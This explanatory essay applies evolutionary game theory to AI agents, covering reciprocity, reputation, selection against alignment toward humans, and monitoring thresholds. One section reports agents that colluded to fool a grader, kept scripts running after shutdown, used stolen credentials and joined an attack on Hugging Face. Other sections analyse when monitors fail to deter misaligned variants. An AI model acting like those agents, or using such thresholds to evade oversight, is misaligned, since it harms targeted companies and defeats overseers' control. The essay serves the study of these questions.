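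Agents misread messages and lose connections, so one will occasionally defect by accident. If both play tit-for-tat, the partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first agent goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, together earning 2 a round instead of 4, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In a very long series, two tit-for-tat agents cooperate only half the time, however rare mistakes are.

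Mistakes also give unconditional cooperators an advantage. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns an agent 1.7 more than defecting, even straight after that partner has defected, so an agent that never retaliates does slightly better than the tit-for-tat residents. Selection then favours unconditional cooperation, which spreads only by drift when there are no mistakes. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) identify both weaknesses of tit-for-tat, its inability to correct mistakes and the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

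*Generous tit-for-tat* addresses the first weakness by forgiving some defections. If it forgives a share g of them, cooperating now raises the chance that it cooperates in the next round from g to 1. Cooperation is then worth wb(1 − g) − c to its partner, which is positive as long as

g < 1 − c/(wb)

The limit on forgiveness here is also 17/27, or 63%, because a rare defector earns as much from a population that forgives 63% of defections as from one in which 63% of agents never retaliate. Forgiveness therefore reduces how far the population can drift toward unconditional cooperation before defectors can spread. If the residents forgive a third of defections, defectors can start to spread when 44% of the population cooperates unconditionally, instead of 63%.

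If an AI agent loses its record of a partner and starts again with cooperation, the effect is the same as forgiving the partner's past defections. With these payoffs, an agent that forgets two out of three defections is too lenient to keep defectors out.

Another remedy is *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov. The agent repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 2 in the last round, and switches if it earned 0 or −1. If one agent defects by accident, it earns 3 and defects again, while its partner earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) found that the strategy did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

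Win-stay, lose-shift has the advantage over generous tit-for-tat that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 3 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators are no longer neutral and lose ground. But it does worse against permanent defectors, because it returns to cooperation every other round and loses 1 each time. A defector earns 15.8 from it over a series, compared with 3 from tit-for-tat, though this is still below the residents' 20. In general, win-stay, lose-shift holds off permanent defectors only if w > c/(b − c), so the benefit b must be more than twice the cost c.

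Mistakes also violate one of the assumptions behind Boyd and Lorberbaum's result. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be an ESS if agents always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible history of play, including those that only mistakes produce. Tit-for-tat fails this requirement because retaliating lowers its payoff by 1.7. Win-stay, lose-shift can meet it if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough and mistakes are rare enough, according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*.

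Mistakes do little to keep defectors out if they are very rare. They help because they make agents punish now and then, so an agent that can't punish does worse. When mistakes are very rare, it does only slightly worse. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) cites a result implying that vanishingly small error rates have a vanishingly small effect on which strategies evolve.

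The stability of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on both agents moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions* finds that when agents take turns, as they often do when exchanging requests and replies, no cooperative strategy based only on the last round is evolutionarily stable once mistakes are possible. Less cooperation often evolves as a result, though the drop is smaller than the loss of stability would suggest.

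It isn't settled which of these strategies copes best with mistakes. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that deterministic strategies tended to sustain cooperation better than randomising ones, which counts against generous tit-for-tat. It also found that strategies that track only the partner's recent moves can be more robust to noise than those that track both agents' moves, such as win-stay, lose-shift.

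### Reputation

Many agents in a large market will deal with each other only once. They can still return cooperation and defection in kind if they hear how their partners have treated others. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and each agent knows its partner's record with probability q. The residents earn b − c and a rare defector earns b(1 − q), so the defector fails if q > c/b. The condition for tit-for-tat is the same, except that the probability of another round replaces q.

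Judging an agent that refuses to help is harder. If every refusal counts against an agent, it damages its own reputation by turning away a defector. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies rules with this feature, in which each agent's record counts its past defections, whatever prompted them, and two agents cooperate only if both counts are below some limit.

With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, G is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and L is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. The paper shows that cooperation under these rules can resist mutants if G < L/(1 + L). In the donation game, G and L are both c/(b − c), so the condition never holds. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, G is 1/2 and the limit is 1/3. A marketplace that published only a count of each agent's defections would not have this guarantee, even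 if every count were accurate.

Better rules take into account whom the agent refused. In the 2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight such rules, known as the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation. Under all eight, helping a good agent earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, but a good agent that refuses to help a bad agent keeps its good reputation. The rules differ on some other cases, such as whether a good agent that helps a bad one loses its good reputation.

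*Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) compares the eight rules in a model where both opinions and help can take any value from 0 to 1. Only the four rules that approve of a good agent helping a bad one keep full cooperation stable when agents misjudge each other. Three of them correct small errors, and under the fourth the errors neither grow nor disappear. Under the other four rules, agents' opinions of one another settle lower, between 0 and about 0.65.

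The three error-correcting rules also resist small mutations. An agent that judges others slightly differently, or helps slightly less, earns less than the residents in any donation game where b exceeds c. This holds when each agent acts on its own opinions.

When agents hold private opinions of one another, however, one error can spread even if they all follow the same rule and mean to cooperate. Suppose agent A wrongly believes that B is bad and refuses to help it. C, which thinks well of B, sees A refuse to help a good agent and thinks less of A. C may then refuse to help A, and agents that think well of A will think less of C in turn. Mun and colleagues note that earlier research generally finds cooperation more vulnerable to noise when agents cannot reconcile their opinions.

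In the model, pooling everyone's opinions into an average, as a rating system does, makes disagreements disappear faster. But it also removes the disadvantage of slightly faulty judgment, because the residents' opinions outweigh the faulty ones and every agent acts on the average. In simulations with 50 agents, 10% of them mutants with such judgment, the mutants earned as much as the residents. Mutants that helped less still did worse. A rating system would therefore keep out agents that behave badly but allow the ability to judge to decay, much as tit-for-tat populations lose the ability to retaliate.

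Pooling opinions may also fail to produce agreement. Mun and colleagues suggest that if agents give more weight to the opinions of those they already think well of, one group may respect an agent that everyone else regards as a villain. They did not model this case, but it seems a real possibility where each company's agents mainly trust one another.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reputation rule to be evolutionarily stable when agents make errors. It also describes "equalizer" norms, which give every mutant the same fixed payoff, so selection neither favors mutants nor removes them.

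### Meeting one's own kind

Everything so far assumes that agents meet at random. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, they need neither memory nor reputation. Let r measure how much more often an agent meets its own type than the other type does. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally, a cooperator's partner is a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner is one with probability (1 − r)x. The payoffs are then

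cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so cooperators do better whenever

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton devised in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. For b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed 1/3. The condition doesn't depend on the share x, so there is no tipping point. As long as r stays above the threshold, cooperators can spread when they are rare and repel an invasion of any size.

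A smaller r still helps when agents also reciprocate. A rare tit-for-tat agent among defectors meets its own type with probability r and earns 20r − (1 − r), so it can invade if r exceeds 1/21, a little under 5%. Drift also becomes less dangerous, because defectors spend some of their meetings on each other. With r = 0.1, defectors can start to invade only when unconditional cooperators exceed 71% of a tit-for-tat population, instead of 63%. With r = 1/3, defectors can't invade whatever the share of unconditional cooperators. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* found, with a much larger set of strategies, that adding a little non-random meeting to repeated play led to high levels of cooperation.

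Tit-for-tat can fail to keep defectors out when agents are free to leave their partners. Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that could end a partnership after any round and look for a new partner, with no information about that partner's past. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium under these conditions, because a mutant can defect in the first round, leave, and do the same to its next partner. The mutant earns 3 per round, while the residents earn 2. The strategies that survive begin each partnership with one or more rounds of defection and cooperate only with partners that stay.

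Being able to leave a partner nevertheless raised average cooperation by 42% over the range of parameters simulated. Cooperators keep their partners, while defectors return to the pool, where they increasingly meet other defectors. Populations also escaped universal defection sooner. But Graser and colleagues prove that indirect invasions remain possible, so cooperation still isn't permanent.

Copies of one AI model have r = 1, as clones do, only if a new variant would also work only with copies of itself. Suppose customers deploy teams of ten agents and every agent in a team runs the same version. A defecting version then works only with itself and earns 0, while a cooperating version earns 2. In this case r is 1, and cooperation wins whenever b exceeds c.

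Suppose that one agent in a cooperative team rewrites its instructions and starts to defect. All ten agents still run the same model, but the other nine keep cooperating, so the defector earns an average of 3 per partner while its teammates earn about 1.7. If the others copy whichever teammate does best, defection will spread through the team. If customers copy whole teams instead, the variant is at a disadvantage, because its team averages 1.8 per agent and an unaffected team averages 2. A developer who wants the protection of Hamilton's rule should therefore replace or copy whole teams. This protects cooperation among misaligned copies equally well, since b and c measure only what the agents do for one another.

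## Why is service to humans harder to sustain than cooperation among agents?

When a cooperator gives up 1 unit so that another agent gains 3, agents as a group gain 2, but they lose all the output that an aligned agent gives to humans. Most of what protects cooperation therefore does not protect service to humans.

Cooperators benefit from being grouped together because they receive one another's help, but aligned agents get nothing from one another's gifts to humans. Suppose whole teams are copied, and two teams both cooperate internally, but one of them is aligned and gives a tenth of its output to humans. The aligned team keeps 1.8 per agent, while the misaligned team keeps 2. If the teams start at the same size and multiply by those factors each generation, the misaligned team is almost three times as large after ten generations.

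Tit-for-tat doesn't help either, because an agent that helps a human gives its partner agent nothing to reciprocate. Service gives an agent an advantage only if humans reward it or monitors penalise misaligned agents.

People who prosper don't automatically favour the machines that helped them. Suppose that aligned agents make humans richer, and humans spend the money on computing that raises every agent's growth by 20%. The aligned team now multiplies by 2.16 per generation and the misaligned one by 2.4, but the ratio between them is unchanged, so the aligned team falls behind as fast as before. Lo and Zhao prove in their model that if humans support all AI lineages equally, selection favours zero alignment, however much AI depends on humans. This is a problem for Samuel Butler's 1863 supposition that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. The result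 would be different if people spent their gains on the lineage of the agent that helped them, because they would then be rewarding service specifically.

### What humans can give back

Lo and Zhao model how such rewards could work. They measure time in AI generations, each a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. Each lineage inherits a policy that sets the probability f that each of its many instances acts in an aligned way.

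In a normal generation, a misaligned instance earns enough to create m new instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of those earnings on a service to humans. (In this section, c is the cost of alignment, not the cost of helping in the donation game.) With probability p, the generation is instead one in which a shock hits every instance of the lineage at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance leaves A copies through the lineage's own efforts, and H more if humans restore it.

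Humans support an aligned instance with probability t, their targeting accuracy, and a misaligned one with probability 1 − t. Their support takes the form of restoration after a shock, and in normal generations a reward, such as hardware or data, worth a fraction B of normal earnings. The average numbers of copies are:

| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | tH + A | m(1 − c + tB) |
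| Misaligned instance | (1 − t)H + A | m(1 + (1 − t)B) |

With t above 1/2, the aligned instance always does better in a shock. It also does at least as well in a normal generation if

(2t − 1)B ≥ c

and selection then favours full alignment. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2t − 1 in place of relatedness. If alignment costs 10% of earnings, the reward must be at least 10% with perfect targeting, 20% if t is 0.75, and 50% if t is 0.6. At t = 0.5 no reward is large enough.

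Ordinary commerce probably meets this condition for many services. A customer who can see that one agent does better work will pay more for it, and the extra payment often exceeds the cost of doing the work well. The condition is harder to meet when people can't easily check the service, or when the people who benefit aren't the ones paying.

### Alignment as insurance

Some alignment can survive even if rewards don't make up for the growth it sacrifices, because it protects a lineage against shocks. Suppose p = 0.05, c = 0.10, m = 2 and H = 1, with perfect targeting and no rewards, and a lineage can't restore itself. A fully misaligned lineage averages 1.9 copies per instance, compared with 1.76 for a fully aligned one, but the first shock wipes out the misaligned lineage because humans restore none of it.

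A lineage in which half the instances act in an aligned way does better than one in which all or none do. It halves in a shock and multiplies by 1.9 in a normal generation, while the fully aligned lineage holds steady in a shock and multiplies by 1.8 otherwise. Over 100 generations with five shocks, the mixed lineage grows about five times as much as the fully aligned one. Selection over many generations favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which falls sharply when a lineage nearly dies out.

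When (2t − 1)B is less than c, and t is above 1/2, the share of aligned behaviour that maximises long-run growth is

f = p[1 + (1 − t)B] / [c − (2t − 1)B] − (1 − p)(1 − t)/(2t − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2t − 1)

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the insurance value of alignment, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with alignment's net cost. Leakage is the protection that misaligned instances get when humans restore them by mistake. Substitution is the protection that the lineage provides for itself.

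For example, suppose p and c are still 0.05 and 0.10, but humans target with 95% accuracy and the lineage's own restoration capacity is a tenth of what humans offer. Without rewards, the hedge is 0.50, leakage is 0.05 and substitution is 0.11, so f is about 0.34. Aligned instances give 10% of their earnings, so only about 3.4% of the lineage's normal earnings go to humans. A 5% reward would raise f to about 0.75, even though it covers less than half of alignment's cost.

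Insurance alone sustains little alignment when shocks are rare. Without rewards, alignment (f) can't exceed p/c, so a 2% chance of a shock (p) and a 10% cost (c) allow at most 20% alignment. At those values, humans also need to target with more than 86% accuracy to get any alignment, even from a lineage that can't restore itself.

The calculation also assumes that instances choose independently, so a lineage can be partly aligned. This is questionable for copies of one model, which may all respond to a situation in the same way. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which every instance in a lineage takes the same action in a given generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with 95% accuracy and no rewards, full alignment wins only if the lineage's own restoration capacity is below about 9% of the human capacity. At 10% it loses, and f falls from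 0.34 to zero.

### How the advantage erodes

A lineage that can restore itself has less reason to earn human help. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, alignment doesn't survive without rewards once A reaches about 20% of H, even if humans target their help perfectly. Insurance can therefore stop working before AI systems become independent, or even before they can do as much for themselves as humans can do for them.

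Lineages may also choose between serving humans and keeping their own backups as protection against shocks. Suppose a lineage starts with no restoration capacity of its own, p is 0.05, c is 0.10, t is 0.95 and H is 1. Spending 1% of its normal earnings on service to humans then yields an extra 0.09 copies per instance after a shock. If spending the same amount on backups yields more than 0.09, selection favours spending on backups alone. Near the switching point, the lineage gives up about 4.5% of its earnings either way, but after the switch none of it goes to humans. A small improvement in backup technology could therefore end alignment abruptly.

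Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans have a fixed capacity to restore failed systems, each instance's share of that capacity shrinks as instances multiply. In the earlier example, where A is a tenth of H, alignment would disappear once the AI population had grown to about 4.2 times its original size. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks shrink the population from time to time, and alignment may return. This dilution matters less when one repair can fix many instances, since a patch to a model's weights can restore a million instances as easily as a thousand.

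The remaining weakness is that working out which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit from the alignment that others' effort produces. Lo and Zhao model two types of people, those who target their support and those who give it indiscriminately. If both benefit equally from aligned AI, those who target make an extra effort for no extra benefit, and their type dies out. In the example where A is a tenth of H, about 58% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any alignment.

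If people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, there is a tipping point. Above it, more targeting produces more alignment, which makes targeting more worthwhile. Below it, targeting disappears.

In the model, people inherit targeting as a trait, so this selection takes human generations, which seems too slow to matter much for AI. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A company that audits its AI suppliers pays for the audit, while its competitors may get better-behaved agents without paying. This is less of a problem when customers pay for agents that serve them, because the benefit is then mostly private. It is likely worse for alignment that protects third parties.

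Once humans stop distinguishing between agents, the alignment that developers built in can fade. With c at 5%, rare shocks and 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to misaligned instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation. Change is much slower when selection still favours some alignment. In three simulated cases, populations that began highly aligned typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to their long-run level. How AI behaves soon after controls end may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in the long run.

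### How much alignment do humans need?

Partial alignment may not be enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao add a simple model of that population, in which aligned AI activity helps people, misaligned activity harms them, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, humans eventually decline unless at least half of AI activity is aligned. The 34% in the example is below that threshold.

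Selection produced enough alignment in 2.4% of 400,000 sampled parameter combinations when AI received no rewards and couldn't restore itself. A reward of 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%. The parameter ranges are illustrative, so these percentages aren't probabilities of survival, but they suggest that rewarding AI for service in ordinary times does far more for alignment than rescuing it after failures.

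Humans do have some protection if AI depends on them completely to recover from shocks. As the human population shrinks, each shock destroys more of the AI population, which reduces the harm to humans. Under the model's assumptions, such an AI population can't drive the number of humans to zero, even if it is mostly misaligned.

If AI can restore itself, luck may matter a great deal. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, human numbers and alignment began to reinforce each other within ten human generations. Early shocks helped because they slowed the growth of AI while humans built up their capacity to support it.

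### When several AIs care about humans

So far, AI has served humans only because it benefited from doing so. An AI might instead give humans resources because it cares how they fare. Mohseni shows that this kind of care is a public good among AIs that have it, because a gift from any one of them satisfies the others too.

Suppose two AIs have 100 units each. One would give until humans had 40 units, and the other until humans had 20. The more caring AI gives 40, and the other gives nothing because humans already have more than 20. The less caring AI therefore keeps 100 while the more caring one keeps 60. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the less caring one pulls ahead. Eventually the more caring AI has too little left to make a difference, and humans get about 20, the amount the less caring AI is willing to guarantee.

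In general, an AI in Mohseni's model gives to humans only if every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has. If any AI with resources cares too little to keep humans above their pre-AI standard of living, humans eventually fall to that standard or below it, so one well-aligned AI among several is not enough.

This result assumes that the AIs care about how humans end up, not about their own conduct. An AI trained to give humans a tenth of its output whatever others do would avoid the free-rider problem, because it would keep giving even when others gave. But it would still grow more slowly than an AI that gave nothing.

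### Agents that gave up their own success

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show how far agents can cooperate without serving humans. Each was supposed to attack a program through a particular software flaw, but many tasks were accidentally impossible, which gave the agents a common interest in fooling the grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes agents that risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

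Some agents volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If no easier version loaded, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. One coordinator approved such a test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Another agent agreed to try a method of resetting its computing environment and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends soon after the attempt.

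Some other agents set up scripts to send information about the grader back to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

That reasoning makes the sacrifice look smaller. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their scores by seeing an improperly obtained answer, and recruiters sought out agents with little budget left. An agent with more to lose might refuse. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts removed its own just before submitting, because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%.

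METR nonetheless found that agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and found those agents often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

The cases don't show that such cooperation would survive selection, because nobody was copying the agents based on how well they performed. Almost all the agents were also instances of a single model. An instance that ends its run early loses its task, but the model's weights remain intact, so the sacrifice harms the lineage much less than an animal's death harms the spread of its genes.

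*AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin, who stresses that they are only hypotheses. The agents may have given in to pressure because training makes models agreeable, imitated the solidarity found in human writing, or learned the behavior from training that rewards groups for shared goals. None of these explanations implies that the agents would make similar sacrifices for humans.

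The agents came closest to serving humans when they held back. METR describes one that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, although agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

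## How much monitoring, and how large a penalty, keeps misaligned variants out?

If rewards don't cover what aligned agents give up, humans can still keep misaligned variants out by penalizing them enough. Mohseni calculates how large the expected penalty has to be. Suppose each agent produces 1 unit per period. An aligned agent gives h of it to humans and keeps 1 − h. A misaligned agent gives nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q (the meaning of q throughout this section) and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. The penalty can be anything that reduces the variant's resources, including customers leaving it or its developer retiring it.

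If agents grow in proportion to what they keep, the share z of misaligned agents follows

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(h − σq)

and misaligned variants invade exactly when σq is below h. With h = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, monitors have to catch more than 40% of misaligned agents per period. At exactly 40%, the misaligned variant is a neutral mutant and can spread by drift.

The sign of h − σq doesn't depend on z, so there is no tipping point as long as q stays fixed. Monitors that catch 50% of misaligned agents will eventually eliminate them, even if they start as 90% of the population. At 50% detection, though, a rare misaligned variant takes about 14 periods to halve relative to the residents, compared with about 3 periods at 90% detection.

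The more of their output aligned agents give to humans, the more monitoring it takes to keep misaligned variants out. If aligned agents gave half their output, taking half of a caught variant's resources would not keep variants out even if monitors caught every one. A variant can't lose more than everything it has, so even under the harshest penalty, the probability of catching it (q) must be higher than the share of output aligned agents give to humans (h).

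Economists have analysed crime in much the same way since Gary Becker's work in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his approach to AI. In Becker's model, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Misaligned agents don't have to make this comparison, because selection removes variants that lose more than they gain, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

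### Monitors from the same population

Developers often have one AI model check the work of another, so the monitors may belong to the population they watch. Mohseni models this by supposing that only aligned agents report misaligned ones. If q₀ is the chance of detection before any misaligned agents have spread, detection falls to q₀(1 − z) once they make up a share z. The expected loss σq₀(1 − z) equals h at

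z† = 1 − h/(σq₀)

This is a tipping point. With h = 0.2, the largest invasion the population can absorb is:

| Initial detection (q₀) | Caught agents lose half (σ = 0.5) | Caught agents lose everything (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.3 | none | 33% |

If q₀ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, monitors catch 45% of misaligned agents when 10% of the population is misaligned. Misaligned agents then lose an average of 22.5% of their resources, more than the 20% they save by giving nothing, so their share of the population shrinks. When 30% of the population is misaligned, monitors catch only 35% of misaligned agents and the average loss is 17.5%, so their share grows, which lowers detection further.

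Releasing a few misaligned agents as a test would not reveal this weakness, because internal and outside monitors do equally well while misaligned agents are rare. But a faulty update that reached 60% of agents would push every population in the middle column past its tipping point. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) similarly finds that when agents meet at random, punishment sustains cooperation only if the initial share of cooperators is above a threshold.

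Mohseni's assumption that misaligned monitors would stay silent may be wrong, because a misaligned agent might gain by reporting its rivals. If misaligned monitors reported half as much as aligned ones, the 20% in the table would become 40%. But they might also falsely accuse aligned agents. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents they watch may also share those agents' faults.

Chassang suggests treating detection and communication as alignment objectives, so that agents can recognise problematic behaviour and explain to others what is wrong with it. This would raise q₀ in Mohseni's formula. If a population's agents all behave well but never notice or report misbehaviour, and nobody else is watching, q₀ is zero and any misaligned variant can invade.

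### How many monitors are enough?

The share of agents that must act as monitors varies between populations. In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015), each punisher in a group of N adds B/N to a defector's fine. If a share m of the group punishes, the fine is mB, so defecting is no longer advantageous when m exceeds the net gain from defecting divided by B. The critical share is 20% if B is five times that gain, and 10% if it is ten times.

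The gain from defecting can also vary widely. In *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game*, Alfaro and Sanjuán (2022) simulated groups of five in which each cooperator contributes 1 unit to a pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally among all five members. With a multiplier of 3.6, a contributor gets back 0.72 of its own unit, so defecting saves 0.28. Each punisher fines a defector 0.125, so it takes three punishers among the other four members to make defection unprofitable. With a multiplier of 4.5, defecting saves only 0.10 and one punisher is enough.

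Alfaro and Sanjuán also tried a version in which defectors pay a single fine if their group contains any punishers, so additional punishers hardly matter once every group has one. This version produced less cooperation because fines from several punishers no longer accumulated, but a larger fine could make up for that.

### What keeps outside monitors working?

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would remove the tipping point. But outside monitors need a reason to keep looking once they seldom find anything. The inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement, shows why such a reason is hard to provide.

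*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses a version of the inspection game in which a citizen gains g from a crime and incurs a penalty p if an inspector checks. Crime is advantageous when the inspection rate is below g/p, just as misalignment is when q is below h/σ. Inspectors bear a cost for each inspection and earn a reward for each crime they find, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the crime rate exceeds the ratio of the cost to the reward.

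Suppose a monitor loses 1 unit of payoff for each inspection and gains 10 for each misaligned agent it catches. In equilibrium, 10% of agents are misaligned, whatever the penalty. With h = 0.2, raising the penalty σ from 0.5 to 1 only lets monitors cut their inspection rate from 40% to 20%. Under the replicator dynamics, the rates of misalignment and inspection cycle around these values and average out to them.

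The penalty does matter in a finite population, because chance eventually carries the population to one extreme or the other. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties suppressed crime when they were either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and that intermediate penalties did worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again made no difference. If crime started below the cost-to-reward ratio, everyone ended up a criminal, because all the inspectors stopped inspecting before crime became common. The simulated inspectors only copy one another, so none resume once all have stopped. A human authority could order inspections to resume if it noticed in time.

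Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar result for one AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. If the auditor gains 1 for catching a misaligned answer and loses 0.1 on every audit, 90% of answers are aligned in equilibrium. This falls to 60% if the auditor loses a further 0.5 whenever it audits an aligned answer. The penalty on the answering model affects only how often the auditor checks. Full alignment under constant auditing can be an equilibrium only if the auditor loses nothing by auditing an aligned answer, which suggests rewarding monitors for doing audits as well as for catching misaligned answers.

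They also found that training doesn't move the two models toward this equilibrium, so they tried adjusting the rewards as training went on. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs or abstained, while another wrote tests meant to expose bugs. An algorithm switched among eight sets of rewards and penalties, favouring those that had worked best. The share of problems on which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards.

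On 400 problems from another benchmark, the same model submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, and code is unusually easy to check, so the experiment is weak evidence about monitoring deployed agents, though it does show that a monitor's rewards can matter as much as the penalties it triggers.

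Outside monitors may also become corrupt. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026), regulators copy other regulators who earn more. If corruption costs them nothing, they all become corrupt, although taxpayers who cluster together may still comply if the public good is productive enough. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) adds corruption to a game with cooperators, defectors and punishers. Under some conditions the three types dominate in turn, and under others cooperation collapses. Putting monitors in a separate organisation is therefore not enough if the most profitable ones get copied, so someone has to select them for accuracy.

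### Mistakes, costs and delays

Monitors sometimes accuse aligned agents. Suppose they do so with probability a, and take the same fraction σ of what the agent holds. Aligned agents then keep (1 − h)(1 − σa), and misaligned variants fail to invade only if

q > h/σ + (1 − h)a

With h = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, a false accusation rate of 10% raises the required detection rate from 40% to 48%. A harsher penalty lowers the original 40% but not the 8 percentage points added by false accusations. If monitors accuse cooperators and defectors equally often, no penalty will keep defectors out.

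When misaligned agents are rare, even fairly accurate monitors mostly flag aligned ones. If 1% of agents are misaligned, and monitors catch 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, about 85% of the flagged agents are aligned. Developers may stop acting on flags that are usually wrong, and misaligned agents would then go unpenalized.

Monitoring also takes resources. If each aligned agent uses 5% of its output on it, the expected loss for misaligned agents must exceed 0.25 instead of 0.2, so monitors have to catch 50% of them. Some aligned agents may also leave the monitoring to others. If humans provide the resources instead, the invasion condition doesn't change, but they end up worse off if monitoring takes more than the 20% they receive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that agree to restrain AI development, has a similar limit. Faster detection helps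 enforce the agreement, but neither country will join if the burden of verification exceeds its gain from cooperating.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI users and developers. In the model, developers reliably cooperate only when the punishment is at least about as large as the cost of safety. Users adopt trust-based strategies mainly when the cost of monitoring is below about 0.2, but this threshold depends on the model's other payoffs and doesn't carry over to real systems.

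The length of a period also matters, because q is the chance of detection per period. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that inspectors find violations at a constant rate m, so the chance that they find one within a window of length w is 1 − e^(−mw). In one of its examples, a 32% chance is enough to deter a country from secretly breaking the agreement, even though inspectors take 31 months on average to find a violation. A country that broke the agreement anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

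For AI agents, the window w is the time they take to multiply. A 40% chance of detection within that window requires mw, the detection rate times the window, to be about 0.51. If monitors take two months on average to find a misaligned agent, the misaligned variant will spread unless agents take at least a month to multiply. If agents multiply twice as fast, monitors must find misaligned agents twice as fast to keep the same chance of detection.

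A misaligned variant may also die out even though most of its agents escape in any given period. With h = 0.2 and σ = 1, catching 25% of them per period is enough to make the variant decline. The 75% that escape still matter if a single agent can do great harm.

A late penalty is weaker than a prompt one, even if every defector is eventually fined. Alfaro and Sanjuán delayed fines until after each agent had, on average, five chances to change its strategy. Defectors became more common and punishers almost disappeared, because defectors had more time to spread before being fined.

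AI developers have the advantage that they can retire every copy of a model when monitors find one misaligned copy. If monitors have a 1% chance of catching each misaligned copy, independently of the others, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. This works less well for agents that have each rewritten their own instructions, since finding one misaligned agent reveals little about the rest.

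### Can harsher penalties replace monitoring?

Penalties often take fewer resources than monitoring, which is a reason to catch fewer agents and punish them more. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) offers some support for this approach, finding that punishment helps sustain cooperation when defections are hard to detect. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies people who game an algorithm's criteria, finds that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through the product of the two. But combinations with the same product aren't equally good for welfare. In Mohseni's model, halving q and doubling σ leaves the invasion condition unchanged, but each wrongly accused aligned agent loses twice as much.

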